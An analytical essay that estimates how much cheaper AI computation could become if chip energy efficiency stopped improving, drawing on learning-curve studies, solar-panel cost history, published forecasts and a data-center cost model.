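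### Would companies spend less on research?

If progress slowed, the same research spending could support many more years of sales. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports Ajeya Cotra's estimate that this could roughly halve the cost of computation. Cotra expects the cost to halve again from spreading the purchase price of hardware over a longer period, and a third time from larger production volumes, specialization and more careful optimization.

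The first of these factors looks far too high for today's accelerators. Lower research costs per chip could halve the price only if research made up at least half of it, and all of Nvidia's operating expenses, including research, come to about 8% of its revenue. Its suppliers do research too, but Nvidia's direct costs are about a quarter of its revenue, so even if suppliers spent 20% of their own revenue on research, that would add 5 percentage points. Cotra made the estimate in 2020, when Nvidia sold far fewer AI chips and research probably took a larger share of revenue.

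In Epoch's data center model, Nvidia's operating expenses are about $0.3 million per megawatt a year, or 3–4% of the total cost. Nvidia pays these expenses out of its gross margin, so any saving on them is already counted in a fall in that margin.

Companies might not cut their research budgets at all. Nvidia's quarterly adjusted operating expenses rose 38% in the year to October 2025, from $3.05 billion to $4.2 billion, according to IT-Online. Its operating income rose 62%, so the higher expenses were easier to afford.

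If FLOP per watt stopped improving, companies would still compete on memory, networking and how much of a chip's peak speed programs can use. If a new design got 10% more useful work out of the same power, a buyer could pay 10% more for the whole site and be no worse off. In Epoch's model, that extra 10% is $0.85 million per megawatt a year, or 23% of what Nvidia's products cost. A company that expects its rivals to find such gains can't safely stop looking for them.

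### Larger factories

A factory's costs usually rise more slowly than its output. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, use this formula for factories that make solar panels:

plant cost per panel = cost at the reference size × (plant size ÷ reference size)^(−0.27)

Plant cost here means labor, electricity, maintenance and depreciation, but not materials. Doubling a plant's size lowers this cost per panel by 17%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 46%. The exponent used to calculate these savings is uncertain. An earlier study used 0.18, which reduces the saving from a tenfold increase to 34%.

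Chipmakers have probably already achieved most of the savings available from scale. A new fab costs around $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). At the investment per wafer that CSET estimated for a 5 nm fab, $20 billion buys capacity for about 1.2 million wafers a year. The logic dies for 5 million B200s take only about 256,000 wafers, or a fifth of one fab's yearly output. TSMC can fill fabs this large because it also makes chips for phones and computers, so AI companies already benefit from a scale they couldn't reach alone. If they ordered much more, TSMC would mostly build more fabs of the same kind.

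Advanced packaging is a smaller business, and larger plants may lower its costs more. But even if the whole $1,100 packaging cost of a B200 fell by 46%, that would save only about $500 per chip.

### Wright's law

Learning by doing depends on everything a company or industry has made so far, not on how much it makes now. The usual formula is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936:

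cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage, the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*)

If *b* is 0.322, the learning rate is 20%. A chip that costs $6,400 when manufacturers have made 5 million would then cost $5,120 at 10 million, $4,096 at 20 million and $3,277 at 40 million. The first doubling takes 5 million more chips and lowers the cost per chip by $1,280, while the third takes 20 million more and lowers it by $819.

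The result depends on what counts as production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. That total rises when chips get faster, even if factories make no more of them. Manufacturers gain experience by processing wafers and assembling packages, so a forecast based on H100 equivalents would count too many doublings of production.

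### Learning rates for memory chips

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM sold between 1974 and 1992. They had quarterly shipments for 32 companies but no cost data, so they inferred each company's costs from market prices and market shares. The learning rate ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%.

Experience lowered companies' costs mainly by raising yields, the share of chips that work. Early in a memory chip's production run, as many as 90% of the chips could be faulty, and later the figure could fall below 10%. That change alone cuts the cost of each working chip to about a ninth.

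A B200 has much less room for improvement. If every logic die and every package worked, it would cost about $5,000 to make, 22% less than now. At a 20% learning rate, its cost would fall that far after little more than one doubling of cumulative production. Further savings from learning would have to come from the companies that make wafers, memory and packaging. Learning lowers costs largely by improving yields, so adding its savings to those from better yields would mostly count the same savings twice.

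### Is it learning or shrinking?

The chip industry long quoted a learning rate of 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure to a comparison of average chip prices and total output between 1964 and 1975. Over those years manufacturers also shrank transistors and introduced new products, and their profit margins may have changed.

Shrinking transistors can produce a similar apparent learning rate without any learning. Flamm attributes a 20–30% yearly fall in the cost of a transistor to new process nodes. If cumulative output doubled every year, that fall would look like a learning rate of 20–30%. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai likewise attributes progress in processors to companies repeatedly buying better equipment.

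Irwin and Klenow partly avoid this problem by estimating each generation of memory separately. But manufacturers can move a design to a newer process partway through its life, and the estimates would count some of that saving as learning. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady change in costs over time, the average learning rate stayed at 18%, though the rate for one generation dropped to 1% and the rate for the next rose to 32%. Cumulative output grows over time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

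A later study of DRAM, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning after accounting for companies making several products at once. It also found that learning is strongest early in a product's life.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the cost savings due to learning from those due to smaller transistors. It uses about 17,000 survey responses from chip designers about what foundries charged for wafers between 2004 and 2019. It leaves out memory and adjusts for cost differences between process nodes, so a move to smaller transistors doesn't count as learning. The learning rate depends on whose production adds to a foundry's experience.

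| Production that counts as experience | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| The foundry's own output with the same technology | 4.5% |
| Its output with other technologies as well | 12.4% |
| Other countries' output with the same technology as well | 22.3% |

The highest rate, 22%, applies when the whole industry doubles the total number of wafers it has made. A foundry that doubles only its own total lowers its costs by less, because it also gains experience from wafers made abroad. In that estimate, each foreign wafer adds about a seventh as much experience as one of the foundry's own. If foreign foundries have made seven times as many wafers, the two sources contribute equally, and doubling only its own total would lower the foundry's costs by about 14%, leaving other technologies aside.

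The estimate of how much firms learn from other countries is less certain. It is based largely on the lower prices that late entrants, such as Chinese foundries, charged from the start. Goldberg and colleagues account for wage differences, but they can't rule out that temporary subsidies kept those early prices low.

For accelerators, a learning rate of 10–20% per doubling of the industry's output seems a reasonable guess. A plateau might help companies achieve it, because a stable design would let manufacturers keep building on what they have learned. In Irwin and Klenow's data, experience with one generation of memory clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases, so manufacturers lose much of what they have learned when they redesign chips frequently.

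### How solar panels got 27 times cheaper

The cost of solar panels has fallen far more than their efficiency has risen. Between 1980 and 2012, the cost of making a panel fell from $29.07 to $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars, a factor of 27. The share of sunlight that a panel turned into electricity rose from 8% to 15.2%, a factor of 1.9. If only efficiency had changed, panels would still have cost about $15 per watt in 2012.

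Kavlak and colleagues wrote the cost of a solar panel as an equation with terms for efficiency, materials, wafer size, plant size and yield. They then calculated how much the change in each term contributed to the fall in cost.

| Change | Share of the fall, 1980–2012 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 23% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% | 14% |
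| Lower silicon price | 16% | 3% |
| Less silicon used | 14% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger plants | 11% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −4% | 4% |

The second period is the better guide to what might follow an efficiency plateau. Over those 11 years, panel efficiency rose only from 13% to 15.2%, yet the cost per watt fell by 74%. Larger plants contributed most to that drop, as the typical plant went from making 13 MW of panels a year to making 1,000 MW.

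Solar panel costs have fallen by about 20% per doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s, about the same rate as for memory chips. But Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 7% of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to learning by doing, in the narrow sense of improvements from routine production. They attribute 59% to research and development and 22% to economies of scale. Learning's share could be somewhat higher, because practice may also have helped manufacturers use less silicon and make larger wafers.

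The 20% learning rate for solar panels depended on heavy spending on research and larger factories as the market grew. A chip company that cut its research budget after energy efficiency plateaued shouldn't expect its costs to keep falling along the same curve.

### How accelerators differ

Solar manufacturing had room for many doublings because it started very small. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, a 27-fold fall in cost takes almost 15 doublings, or about 27,000 times the original cumulative production. Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and 27,000 times that is about 190 billion chips. At roughly 2 kW each, including the rest of the server, they would need about 100 times as much electricity as the whole world uses. Solar did not face this limit because panels supply electricity.

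Solar panel makers also cut the silicon needed per square centimeter of panel by 84%, by making their wafers thinner (180 micrometers, down from 500) and wasting less silicon when cutting them. Accelerator makers can save less this way, because raw silicon is a small part of the cost of a logic wafer and HBM needs its extra wafer area for speed.

Up to 23% of the fall in solar panel costs came from outside the industry, according to Kavlak and colleagues. Panel makers bought silicon that chipmakers had rejected and borrowed chipmakers' methods for growing crystals and slicing wafers. Companies that make the most advanced chips have no industry more advanced than their own to borrow from.

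Even solar panels had less room for improvement by 2012. Kavlak and colleagues modeled a scenario in which most of the terms in their cost equation improved by 25%, no panels were faulty and factories were ten times larger. The cost fell to 44% of its 2012 level, or to 55% without the gain in panel efficiency.

### When output stops doubling

NVIDIA (2026) reported that its data center revenue grew by 117% in the year to July. The number of chips probably grew more slowly, because newer chips cost more, but even at a roughly similar rate, cumulative production doubles quickly. The next table shows how much the yearly saving depends on the growth of cumulative production. It assumes that cumulative production grows at the same rate as yearly output, as it eventually does when growth is steady.

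| Yearly growth in output | Yearly fall in cost at a 10% learning rate | Yearly fall in cost at a 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 6% | 12% |
| 20% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

If annual output stops growing, each doubling of cumulative output takes twice as long as the one before. Suppose manufacturers have made 10 million chips and now make 5 million a year. If they doubled their annual output every year, they would complete three cumulative doublings in three years and roughly halve the cost at a 20% learning rate. At a constant 5 million a year, the same three doublings would take 14 years, and the next three would take 112.

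This slowdown could come sooner if chips stopped becoming more energy efficient. Doubling computation would then take twice as much power, and the supply of electricity would limit how many new chips companies could use.

### When growth raises prices

So far, rapid growth in AI has often made hardware more expensive. Nvidia's partners sold the H100 for $30,000 to $40,000 in 2023, when a shortage of advanced packaging capacity at TSMC limited supply, Tom's Hardware reports. An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated that the chip cost about $3,100 to make. Rents for older chips have risen too, with the A100's up nearly 15% in the first months of 2026, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing*. Prices of electrical transformers for data centers have also risen.

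Such increases can cancel years of cost reductions from learning. If HBM rises from $15 to $32 per gigabyte because of the current memory shortage, cumulative production would have to double more than three times at a 20% learning rate to bring the price back to $15.

Shortages do end, as the solar industry's shortage of purified silicon did. Solar demand for the material overtook the chip industry's around 2006, and prices surged between 2005 and 2008. Producers then expanded quickly, and by 2012 silicon cost $26 per kilogram, less than the $36 it cost in 2001.

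Accelerators may get cheaper more slowly because they depend on three makers of high-bandwidth memory and mostly on TSMC for advanced packaging. Learning also favors the largest producers, since a foundry learns much more from its own wafers than from anyone else's. A newcomer therefore starts with higher costs unless it can acquire the leader's methods.

Output decisions can matter a great deal in a concentrated industry. In 1986 the Japanese government agreed with the United States to encourage its chipmakers to produce less memory. Irwin and Klenow estimate that, for two generations of DRAM, this affected the market like a 25% increase in Japanese producers' costs. That increase would exactly cancel the saving from one doubling of cumulative output at a 20% learning rate.

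Learning can also hold prices down temporarily. A foundry that expects experience to lower its future costs has a reason to charge less now to win more orders. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that wafers from Taiwan, most of them probably TSMC's, would typically have cost 9% more if foundries had ignored this benefit. Once a foundry has little left to learn about a process, that reason for low prices disappears.

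## How much cheaper could computation get in total?

If chips stopped becoming more energy efficient, lower margins, cheaper manufacturing and longer service lives could together make computation about 1.4 to 2 times cheaper. Published forecasts range from about 29-fold to more than 800-fold over 20 years, but they depend mostly on chips getting better. Two of them include gains that could still happen if efficiency stopped improving, totaling about eightfold in one and elevenfold in the other. Those gains apply mainly to accelerators, which account for less than half the cost of computation.

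### Cotra's 144-fold gain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecasts when someone will be able to afford enough computation to train an AI model as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. The answer depends partly on how fast computation gets cheaper. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra found room for a gain of about 144-fold in roughly 20 years:

144 = 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2

The factor of 3 comes from more efficient transistors. The factor of 6 comes from chips designed for deep learning, which use numbers with fewer bits and move data faster. The three factors of 2 come from lower research costs per chip, longer use of hardware, and larger scale with more specialization. A plateau in energy efficiency would remove most of the 18-fold gain from the first two factors and leave the eightfold gain from the other three.

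A 144-fold gain over 20 years is growth of 28% a year. Cotra's model uses a slightly faster trend, in which the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. The cap is 10^24 FLOP per dollar, 2.5 million times the 4 × 10^17 that Cotra expected a dollar to buy in 2025. The itemized gains cover only about two of those six orders of magnitude.

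Conventional chips almost certainly can't reach that cap of 10^24 FLOP per dollar. At the electricity price in Epoch's cost model, a dollar buys about 38 million joules for computing. Even if everything except electricity were free, reaching the cap would take about 2.6 × 10^16 operations per joule, or 19,000 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues put the likely limit for conventional chips at about 200 times the H100's efficiency. Reaching the cap would therefore require a different kind of hardware or far cheaper power, so it is of little use for predicting prices after a plateau.

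*Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced Cotra's report, warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast with later data and finds it fairly close on price so far, but much too low on how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. But a few years of data, all from a period when efficiency was improving, can't test the eightfold gain Cotra expected from slower progress.

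Other forecasters expected prices to fall more slowly. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with those of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computing speed halves every 4.1 years, which would make it 29 times cheaper after 20 years.

### Dean's projection and Todd's objection

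Romeo Dean's forecast of 1.4-fold growth a year until 2045 compounds to about 840-fold over 20 years. Dean starts from computing speed per square millimeter of silicon, which has been growing by about 35% a year, with about 25% coming from denser transistors and 10% from better chip design. Dean expects density to grow more slowly, by 10–20% a year, with occasional jumps from new kinds of hardware, and estimates that speed per square millimeter will grow by 25% a year.

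That part compounds to an 87-fold gain. The rest is a fourfold gain from Nvidia's falling margin and 5% a year from cheaper manufacturing, which together multiply to about 11-fold over 20 years.

Speed per square millimeter can't rise 87-fold while FLOP per watt stays the same, because each square millimeter would give off 87 times as much heat. Better cooling might allow some increase, but it would save only silicon, and a B200's logic dies account for less than 2% of the cost of computation.

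| Forecast | Gain over 20 years | Part that doesn't depend on better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's itemized gains | 144-fold | 8-fold |
| Cotra's price trend | 256-fold | No breakdown |
| Dean | about 840-fold | about 11-fold |
| Superforecasters' median | 29-fold | No breakdown |

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, objected that Dean treats chip improvement as a trend that continues by itself. The industry has had to spend exponentially more on research to keep increasing transistor density, and Todd expects AI chip sales to fund most of this research in the future. If spending on AI chips stopped growing, research spending would stop growing too, and he thinks efficiency gains could fall to nearly zero. He acknowledged that sales of phones and other devices might fund enough research to keep density improving.

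Another participant in the discussion replied that semiconductor research takes years to reach products, so most of the benefit from this decade's spending is still to come. They also pointed out that price-performance has kept improving for decades even though nobody could say in advance what would drive it next.

Recent data on transistor density fit Todd's concern. *The pace of progress 4 years later* finds that TSMC's 3 nm process increased the maximum density of chips by only about 35%, which would have taken 16 months if density grew 25% a year. It also notes that TSMC's and Intel's next processes are expected to increase the density of on-chip memory by just under 20%, although logic circuits are still shrinking.

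If Todd is right, a plateau is most likely to arrive when spending on AI chips levels off. The end of spending growth would probably also lower Nvidia's margin but slow the savings from experience.

### An estimate that leaves out money

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much computation the world could ever do, rather than how cheap it could get. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, multiplies the energy that chips could use by the operations they could do per joule, so energy efficiency is its only measure of chip technology.

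For conventional chips, Forethought takes the 200-fold limit from Epoch AI's work and rounds it to two orders of magnitude. Beyond conventional chips, it uses Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. At that limit, a joule can erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, so a joule could power 3 × 10^19 operations. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

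By this measure, a chip that costs a tenth as much but does the same work per joule is no improvement. Forethought's researchers later agreed with a reader that chip technology can improve in ways their measure misses. They chose the measure to keep their estimates for technology and production separate, and they still think the combined limit is right. That defense is reasonable for a limit set by energy, but the estimate gives no information about the price of computation once operations per joule stop changing.

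### A combined calculation

The gains that remain after a plateau all reduce the annual cost per watt, so one cost model is enough to combine them. Epoch AI's model works well for this because it separates purchases from yearly bills. The calculation is:

annual cost per watt = (*N* + *O*) × *R* + *F*

*N* is what the owner pays for Nvidia's products per watt of equipment, *O* is the price of all other servers and networking, *R* is the capital recovery factor and *F* is the yearly cost of everything else. In today's data center, *N* is $15.50, *O* is $8.50, *R* is 0.24 and *F* is $2.71. The result is $8.47, which differs from Epoch's $8.50 because the inputs are rounded.

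The value of *N* is an estimate, but *O* and *N* together match Epoch's hardware budget, and other companies' figures support the split between them. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Broadcom and AMD have estimated that a chip supplier could make roughly $15–20 billion in sales per gigawatt.

*N* is *C* ÷ (1 − *m*), where *C* is what the products cost Nvidia to make and *m* is its gross margin. At a 75% margin, *C* is about $3.90 per watt. B200-class chips account for most of that, using Epoch AI's estimate that each costs $6,400 to make.

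The cautious case assumes modest changes:

- Nvidia's gross margin falls to 60%.
- Packaging yield reaches 95%, which lowers the cost of a B200 to $5,600. Memory, packaging and wafer prices stay where they were in Epoch's estimate.
- Servers and networking last 7 years instead of just under 6.

The generous case assumes much larger ones:

- Nvidia's margin falls to 34%, the margin of UMC, which makes older types of chips in a competitive market.
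- Packaging yield reaches 95%, and the prices of memory, packaging and logic wafers all halve. A B200 then costs about $3,050 to make.
- Servers and networking last 15 years.

The generous case halves a B200's manufacturing cost, which is about what three doublings of cumulative production would achieve at a 20% learning rate, so it already includes learning. Both cases use 10% interest and keep the prices of electricity, buildings and other hardware unchanged.

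| After each change | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $8.47 | $8.47 |
| Lower Nvidia margin | $7.08 | $6.16 |
| Cheaper memory, packaging and logic | $6.84 | $5.55 |
| Longer hardware life | $6.24 | $4.27 |
| Computation is cheaper by a factor of | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The total cost of a million joules would fall from 38 cents to 28 cents in the cautious case and 19 cents in the generous one. At a trillion operations per joule, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^18 operations in the cautious case and 5.2 × 10^18 in the generous one, up from 2.6 × 10^18.

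The generous case requires Nvidia to lose nearly all its pricing power, three memory makers to charge half what they did before the shortage, and accelerators to run longer than anyone has yet run a large group of them. It also leaves out the cost of replacing chips that fail during those 15 years.

### Why the savings overlap

The savings in the generous case can't be calculated separately and added together, because they overlap. On its own, the lower margin saves $2.31 per watt per year, cheaper manufacturing saves $1.61 if Nvidia keeps its 75% margin, and longer life saves $2.60. These add up to $6.52, which would leave an annual cost of $1.95 per watt. But buildings, electricity and other running costs come to $2.71, and none of the three changes affects them.

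Adding the savings together overstates the total because each one reduces the spending that the others can cut. If Nvidia's margin falls first, Nvidia adds less markup to each dollar of manufacturing cost, so cheaper manufacturing saves less. If a rack costs half as much, keeping it for longer saves half as much.

| Change | Cautious: on its own | Cautious: after the other two | Generous: on its own | Generous: after the other two |
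|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Nvidia margin | $1.40 | $1.07 | $2.31 | $0.72 |
| Cheaper manufacturing | $0.38 | $0.21 | $1.61 | $0.33 |
| Longer hardware life | $0.83 | $0.59 | $2.60 | $1.28 |

Cheaper manufacturing loses more of its effect than the other savings when they are combined. If the chip seller's margin falls from 75% to 34%, each dollar saved in manufacturing lowers the price by only about $1.50 instead of $4. A longer chip life then spreads that $1.50 over more years.

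Multiplying the separate gains gives a closer estimate, but it is still too high. In the generous case, the three changes on their own make computation 1.38, 1.23 and 1.44 times cheaper. Their product is 2.45, but the correct answer is 2.0. In the cautious case, the product is 1.39 and the correct answer is 1.36, so the error is small when the changes are small.

Savings from lower research costs, learning by doing and custom chips largely overlap with these three, so they shouldn't be counted separately. A company that already uses Google's TPU v7 at Google's own cost pays about $5.50 per watt in the same model, so it has less to gain. Keeping its hardware for 15 years would make its computation about 1.3 times cheaper, and a fall in Nvidia's margin would save it nothing.

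### Is an eightfold gain possible?

Cotra's eightfold gain is close to the generous case if it applies only to the yearly cost of accelerators. That cost is *C* ÷ (1 − *m*) × *R*, so the gains multiply. The lower margin makes Nvidia's products 2.64 times cheaper, cheaper manufacturing contributes another factor of 1.76, and longer life another 1.83, for a total factor of 8.5.

Cotra's factor of two for longer use is also fairly close to the 1.83 from a 15-year life. Cotra's other two factors of two multiply to four, compared with 4.6 here from margin and manufacturing. However, Cotra attributes one of those factors to research costs, while most of the 4.6 comes from lower profits.

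| Yearly cost per watt | Today | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's products | $3.72 | $1.78 | $0.44 |
| Other servers and networking | $2.04 | $1.75 | $1.12 |
| Buildings, cooling and substations | $1.82 | $1.82 | $1.82 |
| Electricity | $0.59 | $0.59 | $0.59 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes, land, water | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Total | $8.47 | $6.24 | $4.27 |

Even if Nvidia's products became 8.5 times cheaper, the whole data center would still cost half as much as it does today. If all servers and networking, not just Nvidia's products, became eight times cheaper, computation would be 2.5 times cheaper. If the total cost fell eightfold, it would be $1.06 per watt, which is less than the building and its power equipment cost today.

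The same limit applies to the 11-fold part of Dean's forecast. Applied to all computing hardware, it would make computation 2.6 times cheaper.

### What changes the result most

Nvidia's margin matters most in the cautious case and hardware life matters most in the generous case, partly because the cautious case adds little more than a year to hardware life while the generous case adds nine. If accelerators in the generous case lasted 10 years instead of 15, the total gain would be 1.8 instead of 2.0.

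Uncertainty about today's hardware prices has little effect on the gains. Epoch AI's typical figure for frontier data centers is $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, a quarter more than in the cost model. The gains are 1.4 and 2.1 if we use that figure and leave Nvidia's share unchanged.

The starting date matters more. If memory costs $32 per gigabyte, as some buyers may pay in 2027, and Nvidia keeps its 75% margin, today's $8.47 becomes about $10.40. The generous case would then be a 2.4-fold gain, but the extra gain would only reverse that price increase.

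Lower interest rates could help more than further savings on chips, because they also reduce the cost of buildings. If rates fell from 10% to 5%, the cost in the generous case would be about $3.40 per watt, and computation would be 2.5 times cheaper than today. But interest rates depend mostly on the wider economy and could just as well rise.

Slowing down cheap chips to save power would also add something, but probably not much. With hardware as cheap as in the generous case, the simple voltage formula gives a total gain of 2.4. If only the GPUs' share of the power fell, slowing the chips would bring almost no improvement.

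Costs would fall much further only if the parts of a data center unrelated to Nvidia also became cheaper. Suppose that, on top of the generous case, other servers and networking fell to half their price, construction became 40% cheaper, as in China, and buildings lasted 25 years. The annual cost would then be about $2.80 per watt, a threefold gain. Each of these changes is possible, but American construction costs have been rising, and getting all of them along with everything in the generous case would take a lot of luck.

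### One-time gains and continuing ones

Nearly all of these gains can happen only once. After Nvidia's margin falls from 75% to 34%, it can't fall by another 41 points. Packaging yield can't rise above 100%. Keeping chips for 15 years instead of six saves money every year from then on, but owners would have to keep them even longer to save more.

Manufacturing is the main source of savings that could continue, because costs keep falling as long as cumulative production keeps doubling. But these savings would lower the total cost of computation less and less as hardware became a smaller share of it. If hardware prices fell by 5% in a year, the total cost would fall by 3.4% today, but by only 1.8% after all the changes in the generous case.

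If Dean's 5% manufacturing gains continued for twenty years and applied to all servers and networking, computation would be about 1.3 times cheaper than in the generous case. Even that counts some savings twice, because the generous case already halves the cost of making a chip.

The one-time gains are small compared with recent progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI still reported that the performance per dollar of AI chips was growing 49% a year. At that rate, nine months of progress would equal the whole gain in the cautious case, and 21 months would equal the gain in the generous case. The threefold gain with cheaper buildings would equal less than three years of progress.

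The 49% trend covers only the purchase price of chips, so these comparisons are not quite like for like. On price alone, Nvidia's products become 1.8 times cheaper in the cautious case, which would sustain the trend for about a year and a half, and 4.6 times cheaper in the generous case, which would sustain it for a little under four years. The longer-run growth rate of about 33% a year would be easier to match, but the generous case's halving of total cost would still sustain it for only about two and a half years.

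Past gains in performance per dollar came from faster chips rather than cheaper ones. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as fast by a measure that adjusts for shorter numbers. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance. Once energy efficiency plateaus, further gains would have to come from lower chip prices.

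These costs probably wouldn't fall all at once. Margins would shrink as rivals caught up, memory prices would depend on new factories, and a longer service life would take years to prove. If all these changes took 10 years, the number of FLOP a dollar buys would grow by about 3% a year in the cautious case and 7% in the generous one. After that, growth would depend on cheaper manufacturing, buildings and power.
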